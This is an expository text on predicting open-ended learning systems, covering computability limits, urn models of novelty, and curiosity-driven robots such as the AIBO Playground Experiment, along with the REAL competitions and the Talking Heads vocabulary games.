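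People can also learn from simulations of one system what to expect of a similar one. Bedau's second example is a simulated world by Norman Packard in which agents look for resources and their genes determine how they move in response to what they sense. Earlier runs had used fixed mutation rates. When the rate was well below a band between 0.001 and 0.01, the population kept to one strategy, and when it was well above the band, the strategies became a disordered, changing mix. Agents gathered resources best when the rate was around or just below the band. Bedau and a colleague therefore expected that if each agent carried a gene for its own mutation rate, evolution would push the rates into the band, and it did. In one run, they scrambled every agent's movement genes at step 333,333. The average mutation rate rose sharply while the population relearned how to forage, then fell back.

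Nobody could have derived the mutation rate at a given step from the rules without running the simulation, and Bedau classes the whole pattern as weakly emergent. But the researchers expected this kind of result before these runs, and they stated why.

### Questions no program can answer in general

The strongest-sounding limit on prediction comes from Turing's 1936 work on computability. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program would eventually stop. No checker can do this correctly in every case. If one could, someone could write a contrary program that reads the text of a program, runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it read its own text, and does the opposite. The contrary program would loop forever if the checker's result was "it stops", and stop if the result was "it runs forever". The checker would therefore be wrong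 about what the contrary program does when it reads its own text.

Rice's theorem extends this result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as outputting 7 for some input. No checker can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property. A similar argument applies to robots. Suppose a checker could determine, for any controller, whether the robot will ever ring its bell. For any program, someone could write a controller that runs the program while the robot stands still, then rings the bell if the program stops. To be right about every such controller, the checker would have to solve the halting problem.

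These results depend on the words "any" and "ever". A closed simulation can settle whether the robot will ring its bell within three hours, because the controller executes a finite number of steps in that time. A single program may also be easy to predict even though no checker can handle every program in its class. The shoebox robot's program, for example, stops after three hours because its programmer set it to. In Life, patterns can form a working general-purpose computer, so, as Bedau explains, no algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will ever stabilise. The R pentomino is known to stabilise because people watched it do so, but watching alone could not have shown that it would grow forever.

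Real computers also have finite memory. A closed, deterministic machine with finite memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself. In principle, one could therefore always find out what it does. In practice, the number of possible states of a single kilobyte of memory has more than 2,400 digits, so this is little help in predicting a very long run.

Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, connect undecidability to open-endedness. They assume a complete and exact description of the system, which excludes sensitivity to small errors. They call a system open-ended if, whatever state it is in, it later reaches a more complex one. Under some measures of complexity, a program that prints every possible string in order would qualify. They therefore define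 a strong form of open-endedness, in which complexity must not fall significantly along the way, and use three measures that rate random strings as simple.

They also need to define when a system is adapted to its surroundings. Write E for a complete description of the surroundings. The system is adapted at time t if

K(E | state at time t) ≤ ε

where K is the length of the shortest program that can reconstruct E from the system's state, and ε is a fixed limit. One of their illustrations is an organism that has to find food on a grid. It is adapted if a short set of rules is enough to get from its genetic code to the coordinates of the food.

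Hernández-Orozco and colleagues' main theorem concerns a system that becomes adapted at infinitely many times. If the system is also strongly open-ended, no program can list those times. They add that any algorithm can identify only a limited number of them.

1. Suppose a program could list the times. Then that program and a position in the list would be enough to specify any time on it, however late.
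2. Endlessly many positions are numbers with no pattern. The three measures treat a fixed program combined with a patternless number as simple, so endlessly many of the listed times are simple.
3. The rules, the starting state and the time together determine the system's state, so the state at a simple time is simple too.
4. The system's complexity therefore keeps falling back, which strong open-endedness rules out.

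The theorem applies to systems with infinitely many possible states and unlimited time. A robot whose battery runs flat has only finitely many moments of adaptation, so some program can list them all. The theorem also does not show that a strongly open-ended robot exists. It shows that if anyone built such a system, no program could forecast all of its successes. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues offer one example of a strongly open-ended system, adapted from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's model of evolution, but computing it would require a solution to the halting problem.

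### Two urns

We can know very well what many runs will show even when we can't predict a single run. Bedau makes this point about gliders in the Game of Life. Nobody can generally tell from a random pattern whether it will soon produce a glider, but anyone can run many random patterns and measure how often it happens.

The minute at which a robot first does something can work the same way. Suppose the shoebox robot has a 1 in 60 chance of ringing its bell in each minute until it first does so. The textbook *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) shows that an event with chance p per step first happens at step k with probability (1 − p)^(k−1) · p. The chance that the first ring comes in minute 71 is therefore about half a percent, while the chance that the bell rings at some point in the three hours is about 95 percent.

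This calculation assumes that nothing the robot does changes its chances, which is an odd assumption for a learner. An urn model from the mathematician George Pólya is more instructive because each draw changes the odds of later draws. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

If the first ball drawn is red, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, so red is now twice as likely as blue. The chance of drawing red, red and then blue is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The chance of red, blue, red is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12, and so is the chance of blue, red, red. That makes a quarter for two reds in three draws. The chances of zero, one and three reds also come to a quarter each. The pattern continues for any number of draws n:

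probability of exactly k reds in n draws = 1 / (n + 1), for every k from 0 to n

After 98 draws the urn holds 100 balls, and every number of red balls from 1 to 99 is equally likely. As the run goes on, the share of red always settles on a fixed value, but that value differs from run to run and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* singles out this random limit as the urn's remarkable property.

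If twenty people each toss a fair coin 1,000 times, nearly all of them will get between 47 and 53 percent heads. But if they each run a Pólya urn up to 1,000 balls, about four will end up with between 40 and 60 percent red, and about four others with less than 10 or more than 90 percent. The average over many urns is still 50 percent red, but few urns end up close to it.

The early draws matter most. After a single red draw, red has a three in four chance of ending with the majority. The table shows a run in which 8 of the first 10 balls are red and red's share then stays at 80 percent. Its last column gives the standard deviation of the final share, which is roughly the typical error of a forecast.

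| Balls in the urn | Red balls | Best forecast of the final share | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 29 points |
| 10 | 8 | 80% | 12 points |
| 100 | 80 | 80% | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 1.3 points |

At the start of this run, nobody can predict much about how it will end, but by the thousandth ball the outcome is nearly settled. This dependence of a final outcome on early chance events is called historical contingency. A later section discusses signals between evolved robots as a possible example.

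A small change to the rule can remove the variety or make it more extreme. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) describes urns in which the chance of drawing a colour depends on some other function of its number of balls. If the chance is proportional to the square of that number, every draw eventually gives the same colour, but that colour varies between runs. If it is proportional to the square root, the colours end up with equal shares in every run. So whether replicates agree depends on how strongly past success feeds back into future choices. A robot that returned to an object in proportion to its past visits would resemble Pólya's urn. The learning-progress reward works against this feedback, because the bell stops giving reward once the robot has mastered it.

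Pólya's urn has only two colours, so it cannot produce anything new. In 1984 Fred Hoppe published a version that can. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) sets out its rules. The urn starts with a single black ball of weight θ, and every coloured ball has weight 1. The heavier a ball is, the more likely someone is to draw it. Whoever draws the black ball puts it back and adds a ball of a colour the urn has never held. Whoever draws a coloured ball puts it back with another of the same colour. After n draws, the expected number of colours is

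θ/θ + θ/(θ + 1) + θ/(θ + 2) + … + θ/(θ + n − 1)

With θ = 1 this is simply 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which gives the following values.

| Draws so far | Expected number of colours | Chance that the next draw adds a colour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 1 in 11 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 1 in 101 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 1 in 10,001 |

The spread in the number of colours is also known. *Combinatorial Identities via Two Urn Models* (2013) notes that whether one draw adds a colour is independent of whether any other draw does. It follows that the number of colours after 100 draws has a standard deviation of about 1.9. Most runs have between three and seven colours by then, and about one in a hundred still has only one. *On the Golomb-Dickman constant under Ewens sampling* (2026) compares simulated Hoppe urns with the theoretical average share of the most common colour, which for θ =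 1 is about 62 percent of the coloured balls in a long run.

Someone could forecast that a run will produce about seven colours in its first thousand draws and still be unable to name any of them. The rule requires only that a new colour differ from the earlier ones, so something outside the rule determines whether the seventh is mauve or green.

The analogy makes open-ended learning look less limited than it is. Hoppe's rule provides an endless supply of new colours, whereas a robot can discover only what its particular body and pen allow. Nobody has an exact formula for a robot's discoveries either, so researchers have to estimate the statistics from replicates.

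### When novelty runs out

The Hoppe urn's number of colours grows ever more slowly but never stops growing, so it would pass the extrapolation test of Sigaud and colleagues. Suppose instead that a robot can do only 50 distinguishable things in its pen and tries one at random each time. It will have done about 32 of them after 50 tries and 43 after 100, and will take about 225 tries on average to do them all. The robot at first finds new things far faster than the urn adds colours, but it can find nothing new once it has done all 50.

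Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, argued that even the best systems of the time ended up like this robot. Most evolutionary algorithms, they wrote, run for perhaps a couple of days before they settle on a solution or get stuck, and even programs built to keep producing variety were "destined to stop producing anything interesting within days of launching".

Stanley and Lehman had built one of those programs, novelty search, which ignores performance and favours any candidate whose behaviour differs from what came before. It started with simulated two-legged robots that could not walk and produced walkers that were on average significantly better than those from a search that rewarded good walking. Rewarding novelty works well for a while, but there are only so many interesting ways to walk and only so many places to go in a maze. Once the program has found them, it can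 keep generating jittery new movements almost forever, but Stanley and colleagues do not think these matter much.

They argue that such programs search a fixed space of possibilities without enlarging it. In nature, a solution to one problem can create another. Trees evolved as a way for plants to survive, and their leaves allowed giraffes to evolve. The shoebox robot's discoveries rarely have this effect. Learning to ring the bell does not add a fourth object to the pen, though it might allow a new combination, such as driving the ball into the bell.

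In the urn model from *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (2013), drawing an element for the first time adds several brand-new elements to the urn, much as learning one skill might bring others within a robot's reach. If this triggering outweighs the reinforcement of old elements, novelties keep arriving at a steady rate. If reinforcement is stronger, they keep arriving but become rarer.

Jonathan Brant and Stanley tried to get a similar effect by evolving mazes alongside the simulated robots that solve them. Each population had to meet a minimum standard set by the other, and the mazes became more complex as the solvers improved. Stanley and colleagues speculate that, with enough computing power, running such a system for a billion years might yield mazes the size of the solar system. They are not sure this would be open-ended in the sense they care about, because the system would still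 produce only mazes.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. An artificial world called Geb passed the strictest level of Bedau's statistical test for open-endedness. Stanley and colleagues found the result unsatisfying because anyone watching such worlds could see little of interest beyond creatures learning to chase each other or grow faster. Someone who counted every new pattern of movement would report endless novelty from the same world.

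The claim about "days" describes the systems of 2017 and should not be read as a fixed limit. DeepMind's AdA ran for about a month before its novelty also began to plateau.

Once robots run out of new things to do, a designer can more easily predict what another robot like them will do. If twenty shoebox robots in the same pen have each stopped finding new behaviors, and their repertoires largely overlap, a twenty-first will probably do little that the others haven't done. The designer still won't know the order in which it will do these things, or when it will first ring the bell. The list of behaviors also applies only to that pen, so a designer who adds a ramp will have to start a new list.

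## Curious robots in repeated runs of one experiment

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner carried out an experiment much like the one with twenty shoebox robots in the same pen, reported in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007). They put a Sony AIBO, a four-legged robot, on a baby's play mat with toys it could bite or hit, and rewarded it for learning progress. After several runs with the physical robot, they simulated the set-up 200 times and recorded which behaviours appeared and in what order.

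The rewards came from a program called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC). The shoebox robot's reward is a simplified version of IAC. The details affect both what the robot learns and how much its runs differ.

### How Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity works

IAC divides the sensorimotor space into regions and keeps a separate record of prediction errors for each one. It goes through the same steps for every action:

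1. It reads the sensors and lists some possible actions. The motors accept any value within a range, so the list is only a sample.
2. It works out which region each possible action belongs to, given the present sensor readings.
3. It looks up the latest learning progress in each of those regions.
4. It usually picks the action whose region has the highest learning progress. The rest of the time, typically in 35 percent of cases, it picks an action at random.
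5. The region's own predictor, called an expert, predicts the next sensor readings. After the robot has moved, the program squares the prediction error and adds it to the region's list.
6. It stores the experience, and splits the region in two if the region now holds too many.

At first there is only one region. Once it holds a set number of experiences, such as 250, the program splits it in two along one motor or sensor channel. For each possible cut, the program multiplies the variance of the outcomes in each part by the number of experiences there and adds the two results. It then uses the cut with the lowest sum, which makes the outcomes within each part as similar as possible. If the shoebox robot detected sounds mainly after closing its gripper, the program would probably cut between movements that close the gripper and movements that don't.

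Each half then gets a new expert and inherits its share of the old errors. In these experiments, an expert finds the most similar experience in its region and predicts that the same thing will happen again.

IAC compares errors only within a region, which prevents a mistake that an earlier type of curiosity program could make. The earlier type compared the robot's latest errors with the errors just before, whatever the robot had been doing. If a shoebox robot turned from a flickering lamp to a blank wall, its errors would drop at once and it would receive a large reward, although it had learned nothing. It could keep collecting this reward by switching back and forth.

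Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006), in *Discovering communication*, give the calculation. Write e(t) for the latest squared error in a region, e(t − 1) for the one before it, and so on. Then

mean error now = [e(t) + e(t − 1) + … + e(t − θ)] / (θ + 1)

mean error earlier = [e(t − τ) + e(t − τ − 1) + … + e(t − τ − θ)] / (θ + 1)

learning progress = mean error earlier − mean error now

θ sets how many errors go into each average and τ how far back the earlier average ends. Typical values are θ = 25 and τ = 15. Here t counts only the predictions made in that region, so a region's list stands still while the robot is busy elsewhere.

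The following invented errors use θ = 2 and τ = 3, so each average covers three errors.

| Activity of the shoebox robot | Earlier errors | Latest errors | Earlier mean | Latest mean | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling the bell | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Pushing the ball | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Watching the lamp | 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
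| Standing still | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The robot will now pull the bell, except when it acts at random. Once its errors on the bell level off, its learning progress there falls to zero and the ball becomes the most rewarding activity.

Chance can create false progress. If the lamp errors happened to be 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and then 0.7, 0.6, 0.8, the formula would give 0.2. Longer averages reduce this problem. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the false progress is about 0.8 times that of a single error with the settings in the table, and about 0.2 times with the typical settings. But with the typical settings, the program needs 41 errors from a region to fill both averages, so it is slower to detect real progress.

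IAC also looks only one action ahead. Oudeyer and colleagues could have used a standard reinforcement learning method to plan for later rewards, but left it out to make the results easier to interpret.

### Why rewarding raw error traps a robot

Some earlier curiosity programs chose the action with the largest expected prediction error, which would keep the shoebox robot at the lamp. Oudeyer and colleagues give the more worrying example of a robot that keeps driving fast into a wall. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but predicting it would take perfect knowledge of the robot's body and the wall, so the errors and the reward both stay high.

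They tested IAC on this problem with a simulated two-wheeled robot in a room with a toy. The robot could set its wheel speeds and the frequency of a sound, and it had to predict its distance from the toy. For about a third of the frequencies the toy moved at random. For another third it jumped to the robot, which made the distance easy to predict. For the remaining third it stopped, and the distance then depended on the wheel speeds in a way the robot could learn with practice.

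The program had no information about these three ranges, or even about which channel controlled sound. In a run of 5,000 actions, the robot acted at random for about the first 250, then mostly made the sounds that brought the toy to it, and later mostly made the sounds that stopped the toy. It rarely made the sounds that set the toy moving at random.

Oudeyer and colleagues then measured how well the robot could predict its distance from a stationary toy. Random action did best at first, since a third of its actions used the sounds that kept the toy still. IAC caught up after about 3,000 actions in their example, when it turned to those sounds. Over 100 repeats of the comparison, IAC on average stopped improving 2.6 times sooner than random action and ended with a slightly lower error. The time at which IAC stopped improving had a standard deviation of 452 actions. A robot that sought the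 largest error spent its time in uninteresting situations.

### The robot on the play mat

The researchers designed the toy experiment so that they would know in advance which sounds were worth exploring. They called the next set-up the Playground Experiment. It has several versions, and the one in Oudeyer and Kaplan's 2006 paper includes a second robot that answers the first. The earlier example of the calling robot, whose preference is unlikely to have surprised its designers, is a simplified version of this experiment.

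The learning AIBO had seven motor channels:

- two for turning and tilting its head;
- two for the angle and speed of a swipe with a front leg, which the researchers call bashing;
- one for how far it crouched while opening and closing its mouth, which they call biting;
- two for the pitch and length of a vocalisation.

The robot's five sensory channels registered whether it could see a visual tag, whether it had something in its mouth, whether something was swinging in front of its nose, and the pitch and length of any sound it heard. The first three could only be on or off. The program did not specify what any channel was for.

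Three things on or near the mat had tags. The learning robot could bite an elephant's ear attached to the mat, but could not sense any effect from hitting it. It could hit a hanging soft toy, but could not reach the toy with its mouth. The second AIBO was too far away to bite or hit. The researchers had programmed this "adult" robot to imitate the learner's sounds at a lower pitch, but only when the learner faced it while vocalising.

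Most random actions have no effect in this set-up. For example, the robot registers a hit only if it swings its leg at the toy while looking at it, because the sensor that detects the toy's swinging is on the robot's nose.

Oudeyer and Kaplan describe one typical run in detail and divide it into four stages. They define a stage as a period in which the robot does something significantly more often than chance for the first time.

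In stage 0 the robot moved at random, mostly without looking at an object. In stage 1 it concentrated on one kind of movement at a time, but aimed it badly. It tried to bite in all directions, then only looked around, then vocalised in all directions, then went back to biting before it moved on to bashing. Sometimes it tried to bite the adult robot or vocalised at the elephant's ear. In stage 2 it began to use the objects' affordances, meaning what each object lets this robot do with it, and often managed to bite the ear and hit the toy. In stage 3 it concentrated on vocalising towards the adult robot and listening to the adult's imitations.

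Oudeyer and Kaplan say the vocal exchange appears late because it is difficult. Pitch and length can take any value in a range, so they are harder to predict than a sensor that is either on or off.

Oudeyer and Kaplan ran the experiment several times. In most of the runs, badly aimed actions came before well-aimed ones, and the vocal exchange came last. But no two sequences were exactly the same. The number of stages sometimes varied a little, and stages in the middle sometimes swapped places. Each run took between half a day and a day. The paper doesn't give the number of runs, and Oudeyer and Kaplan wrote that they were still working on precise statistics.

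### Two hundred simulated runs

The 200 runs in Oudeyer and colleagues' 2007 paper cannot supply those statistics for the vocal exchange, because they come from a smaller version of the experiment with no adult robot and no sound. The learner had five motor channels, for looking, biting and bashing, and three sensory channels, for detecting a visible tag, something in its mouth and something swinging. The 2007 paper came out a year after the 2006 paper, but the journal received it in March 2005, and the 2006 paper describes its set-up as an extension of an earlier one with a smaller sensorimotor space.

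To build the simulator, Oudeyer and colleagues had the physical robot perform several thousand actions and recorded the motor commands and the sensor readings before and after each one. They then trained a program to predict the later readings from the earlier readings and the commands, and connected IAC to this program instead of the physical playground. This worked because the robot waited after each action until the toys were still, so the result of each action depended only on the readings and commands just before it.

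In each run, the researchers measured how often the robot made each kind of movement and how often it looked at each object. They called a sufficiently high and wide bump in one of the resulting curves a peak. The movement curves had an average of 9.67 peaks per run. The table shows how often particular peaks, or sequences of peaks, occurred. "Badly aimed" means that a peak in biting or bashing did not coincide with a peak in looking at the right object.

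| What happened in the run | Share of 200 runs |
|---|---|
| The robot went through a period of repeated successful biting | 100% |
| Badly aimed biting came before well-aimed biting | 93% |
| A focus on biting came before a focus on bashing | 92% |
| The robot went through a period of repeated successful bashing | 78% |
| Successful biting came before successful bashing | 77% |
| Badly aimed bashing came before well-aimed bashing | 57% |
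| Both biting and bashing went from badly aimed to well aimed | 53% |
| Full sequence: looking around first, then both of these progressions | 34% |

The kind of behaviour a robot learns is much more predictable than the course of its run. All 200 simulated robots learned to bite the elephant's ear, so the true failure rate is probably below 1.5 percent. Someone who had seen these runs could be almost certain that the next robot would learn it too, but if they predicted the full sequence for its run, they would be wrong about two times in three.

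Oudeyer and colleagues consider 34 percent high, given how many sequences are possible, and a rough calculation supports them. Suppose that looking, badly aimed biting, well-aimed biting, badly aimed bashing and well-aimed bashing each produced one peak, in random order. Looking would come first in one run in five, and the two biting peaks and the two bashing peaks would each be in the expected order half the time, so the full sequence would occur in 1/5 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 5 percent of runs. Real runs had more peaks, including repeats. Repeats make it easier to find one kind of peak before another, so the true figure for chance could be higher than 5 percent.

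The figures for bashing are harder to interpret. The 57 percent is hard to compare with a coin toss, because the other 43 percent presumably includes runs in which the robot never aimed its bashing well, as well as runs in which it did so from the start. If the 77 percent counts only runs in which the robot succeeded at both skills, then biting came first in nearly all of those runs, since only 78 percent of all runs included a period of successful bashing. With longer runs, some of the other robots might have learned to bash too.

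In one atypical run, the robot concentrated on bashing before biting, but its actions still went from badly aimed to well aimed in both cases. In another, well-aimed bashing appeared very early, before the robot had concentrated on anything else. These runs used the same program and the same simulated playground as the others. Oudeyer and colleagues compare this variation to that among infants, some of whom learn to crawl before they can sit, while others sit first.

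The simulations also help to explain why the runs differed. In a physical playground, passers-by could set off the sensor that detects swinging, and the robot's movements would never be exactly the same twice. The simulated robots had no passers-by or worn joints, yet their runs still differed. Unless the simulator added its own noise, the differences must have come from IAC's random choices, in sampling possible actions and in sometimes ignoring learning progress. An early lucky hit on the toy would give the program data about bashing that other runs lacked, and the regions it then created would affect what it tried next.

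Still, all 200 runs used a single simulator, which the researchers had trained on one robot with one arrangement of toys, so they can't show how much the results would differ between arrangements. The same is true of repeated attempts at one arrangement in the benchmark by Gläßer and colleagues. Oudeyer and colleagues call their simulator accurate, but they don't report how often its predictions were wrong or whether the physical robot showed the same percentages.

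They also devised their measures after the runs, having already noticed similar patterns with the physical robot. The percentages depend on how high and wide a bump had to be to count as a peak. Different thresholds, or a list of expected sequences written beforehand, might have produced a figure higher or lower than 34 percent for the full sequence.

### What the design favours

The program didn't reward biting or bashing, and the robot had to discover that each worked only with the right object. But the designers had already created both movements. When IAC chose an angle and strength for a swipe, a lower-level routine coordinated the motors in the leg, so the robot didn't have to learn how. It also couldn't walk away from the toys.

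Anyone reading a description of the smaller set-up could therefore have listed nearly everything the robot might achieve. It could look at an object, bite the ear or hit the toy. Runs could still differ in the order of these skills and the time the robot spent on each, but left little room for an unexpected kind of behaviour.

The set-up gives some reason to expect a particular order. Looking takes two motor parameters, biting takes three because the robot also has to crouch, and bashing takes four. Oudeyer and colleagues point out that the usual order in a run matches the number of parameters, from fewest to most. If this is the explanation, the designers influenced the order without writing it into the program. They could test this by adding two parameters to biting, such as its speed and duration, and checking whether bashing then usually comes before biting.

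The toys also simplified the problem, because each responded to one kind of action and had a tag that made it easy to detect. The researchers left time for the toys to settle so that one action could not change the conditions for the next. They wanted to keep the learning time reasonable and avoid having to plan for delayed rewards. In a kitchen, a cup that a robot knocked off the table would still be on the floor when the robot next acted.

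Some of the results may also depend on how IAC divides up the robot's experience. In *Category-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Lee, Walker and colleagues combined IAC's reward with neural networks for prediction and a different way of forming categories, Growing Neural Gas, on a physical robot. Growing Neural Gas represents experience with a network of reference points and adds points as data comes in. Different categories change which experiences the program compares when it calculates progress, so there is no reason to assume that the 34 percent would carry over to such a robot.

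### What later papers say about the vocal exchange

The vocal exchange has attracted more attention than the biting because it suggests that infants might begin to "talk" out of general curiosity, without a special drive to communicate. Oudeyer and Smith (2016) make this argument in *How Evolution May Work Through Curiosity-Driven Developmental Process*. They report that in "most runs" the robot goes from random movement to moving its head, touching an object, grasping an object and finally vocalising to the other robot. But they do not say how many runs there were or how many ended with the vocal exchange. They cite the two earlier papers for these results, but one gives no counts and the other describes an experiment without sound.

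The later accounts also differ on the order of the physical skills. Oudeyer (2015), in *What do we learn about development from baby robots?*, writes that the robot often explores touching objects with its legs before it grasps one with its mouth. In the 200 simulated runs, the robot focused on biting before bashing 92 percent of the time. The accounts may describe different versions of the experiment, or the later ones may simplify. In the 2006 paper's typical run, the robot had a period of biting in all directions before a period of just looking around, whereas the full sequence in the 2007 paper requires looking to come first.

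The accounts agree that development varies between runs. On the project page *Curiosity, intrinsic motivation and information seeking in the self-organization of cognitive development*, Oudeyer calls the typical sequence "only the most frequent" one and adds that the same robot in the same surroundings sometimes develops very differently. Oudeyer and Smith attribute this to chance, small physical differences, and the presence of several attractors. An attractor is a state or pattern that a system moves towards once it gets close enough, as a marble rolls to the bottom of whichever bowl it lands in. On this view, most runs settle into the attractor with the largest bowl, and a few settle into others.

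The idea fits the evidence, but a list of percentages cannot confirm it, because any process that usually does one thing and sometimes another would produce a similar list. A better test would be to copy the complete state of a simulated robot partway through an unusual run and restart it many times with different random seeds. If the robot were in a separate attractor, it should nearly always continue in the same unusual way. If the restarted runs soon returned to the typical pattern, the unusual start would have been a passing accident.

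To look more closely at how a robot might learn to produce speech sounds, Moulin-Frier, Nguyen and Oudeyer (2014) gave a learner a realistic simulated vocal tract and auditory system and rewarded it for learning progress, as Oudeyer and Smith recount. The learner first discovered how to make its voice sound at all, then produced varied but unarticulated sounds, and then simple syllables. While it was still learning to control its voice, the sounds of other speakers had little influence on it. Later, it made more learning progress by imitating them, so it turned from exploring on its own to imitation.

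This vocal tract is much richer than the AIBO's two channels for pitch and length, so the sequence is less obvious from the set-up. The sequence also resembles what infants do. Oudeyer and Smith do not say how many of the learners followed it or how often the stages came in a different order, so their summary is evidence that curiosity can produce this kind of behaviour, but not of how reliably it does so.

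### The REAL competitions

The Playground researchers judged their robot by watching what it did. The REAL competitions (Robot open-Ended Autonomous Learning) instead test whether a robot has learned anything useful from exploring. As in the scheme described earlier, the robot first explores without a task and then has to solve tasks it has never seen. Cartoni, Montella and colleagues (2020) describe the rules and some of their own programs in *REAL-X*.

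The competitors control a simulated arm with seven joints and a gripper. It stands at a table with a shelf and up to three objects: a cube, a tomato can and a mustard bottle. The robot explores for 15 million simulation steps, or nearly 21 hours of simulated time. It then gets 50 tasks. For each one, the program receives a picture of the objects in their target positions, and the robot has 50 seconds to move them there.

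The score for an object depends on its final distance d from the target, in centimetres:

score = (1/4)^(d/10)

An object exactly on target scores 1, one 10 centimetres away scores 0.25, and one 20 centimetres away scores about 0.06. A task's score is the sum of its objects' scores, and the final score is the average of the 50 task scores.

In the easier versions, the program receives the objects' positions or can use a ready-made movement that sweeps the gripper across the table. In the hardest version, it gets only camera images, joint angles and touch readings, and has to control every joint. Nobody puts the objects back during exploration, which Cartoni and colleagues found to be one of the most important difficulties. Each time the arm moves the can, the next action begins from a new situation, so the robot can rarely try the same thing twice, unlike the robot in the Playground Experiment,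 which could repeat an action over and over.

Cartoni and colleagues say that their programs were the first to score above chance in REAL. During exploration, the programs store what each action changed, and they later search for a chain of stored actions that leads to the target. The basic versions choose their exploratory actions at random, but with the ready-made sweep, only about one random action in six moved the object by more than a centimetre. The curious version therefore trains a network to predict whether an action will change anything. It checks up to 1,000 random candidates and tries the first one predicted to have an effect. This rewards having an effect on the world, regardless of learning progress.

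The following scores are for a single object, so the maximum is 1.

| What the program receives and controls | Random actions in the test | Random exploration | Curious exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object positions, ready-made sweep | 0.021 | 0.216 | not tested |
| Camera images, ready-made sweep | 0.021 | 0.222 | 0.234 |
| Camera images, every joint | 0.038 | 0.139 | 0.149 |

The programs clearly learned something. But if the object always ended up at the same distance from its target, a score of 0.234 would mean it was about 10 centimetres away, and 0.149 about 14 centimetres. With two objects, camera images and the ready-made sweep, the version that explored at random scored only 0.095, compared with 0.060 for random actions in the test.

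Curiosity itself added little. The paper's scores are averages over 30 repetitions, and the four scores with camera images have standard errors of 0.005 to 0.007. The two gains from curious exploration, 0.012 and 0.010, are both less than 1.5 times the standard error of the difference, so either could easily be due to chance.

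## Robots that build a shared vocabulary

The robots in the Playground Experiment and the REAL competitions learned alone (the AIBO's neighbour only gave scripted replies). In the Talking Heads experiment, which ran from 1999 to 2001, every participant was a learner. The agents started with no words and had to develop a shared vocabulary.

Luc Steels led the experiment, with a team that included Frédéric Kaplan, one of the Playground researchers. *The Talking Heads experiment* (Steels, 2015) describes the set-up. At each site, two steerable cameras faced a magnetic whiteboard with coloured geometric shapes on it. Each agent was a program with its own store of categories and words, and a camera served as its body. There were far more agents than cameras, so the agents queued, and the system loaded two at a time for a single game. It could also send an agent over the Internet to play in another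 city.

### The guessing game

In what Steels calls the guessing game, one agent (the speaker) sends a word for an object, and another (the hearer) has to find the object. A game goes through these steps:

1. The system picks two agents at random and assigns them the two roles.
2. The speaker points its camera at a random part of the whiteboard. If it finds at least two objects there, the hearer turns its camera to the same part.
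3. Each agent measures the objects on several sensory channels, such as horizontal position, vertical position, brightness and area. All measurements run from 0 to 1.
4. The speaker chooses one object as the topic.
5. The speaker looks for a category that fits the topic and none of the other objects. If it has none, the game fails and it may create new categories.
6. The speaker sends its highest-scoring word for that category. If it has no word, it makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabido".
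7. The hearer looks up the word, finds the object that fits its meaning, and points its camera at it.
8. If this is the topic, the game succeeds. Otherwise the speaker points at the topic, and a hearer that didn't know the word stores it with a guess at its meaning.
9. Both agents adjust the scores of their words.

Steels gives the example of a scene with a triangle and a rectangle. The triangle has a horizontal position of 0.35, a vertical position of 0.40 and a grey value of 0.33. The rectangle's values are 0.70, 0.85 and 0.33. An agent makes categories by cutting a channel in half, then cutting the halves in half, and so on. Once it has cut the vertical channel at 0.5, the category "lower half" singles out the triangle. The grey channel can't distinguish the two objects because they have the same grey value.

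The agents keep making new categories as long as they often fail to tell objects apart, and discard those that prove useless. In one simulation, an agent that had seen only rectangles of a single shade developed no categories for shade until Steels added other kinds of objects.

The hearer cannot observe the speaker's category. If the speaker sends the word "lu" and points at the triangle, which is both low and on the left, "lu" could mean "low" or "left". The philosopher W. V. Quine made the same point with the example of an anthropologist who hears someone say "gavagai" when a white rabbit runs past. Two agents can use "lu" successfully with different meanings until they meet a scene in which the low object is on the right.

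### Two words for "low"

In *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning*, Steels, Kaplan and colleagues explain how agents adjust the scores. After a success, both agents raise the score of the word they used and lower the scores of other words for the same meaning. After a failure, they lower the score of the word they used.

Suppose agent A has invented "lu" for "low" and agent B has invented "bomida". The scores in this example are made up. Each new word starts at 0.5, and its score changes by 0.1 at a time. The hearer guesses the right meaning each time.

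| Game | Speaker | Word | Result | A's scores afterwards | B's scores afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | lu 0.5 | bomida 0.5 |
| 1 | A | lu | B doesn't know it | lu 0.4 | lu 0.5, bomida 0.5 |
| 2 | B | bomida | A doesn't know it | lu 0.4, bomida 0.5 | lu 0.5, bomida 0.4 |
| 3 | A | bomida | Success | lu 0.3, bomida 0.6 | lu 0.4, bomida 0.5 |
| 4 | B | bomida | Success | lu 0.2, bomida 0.7 | lu 0.3, bomida 0.6 |

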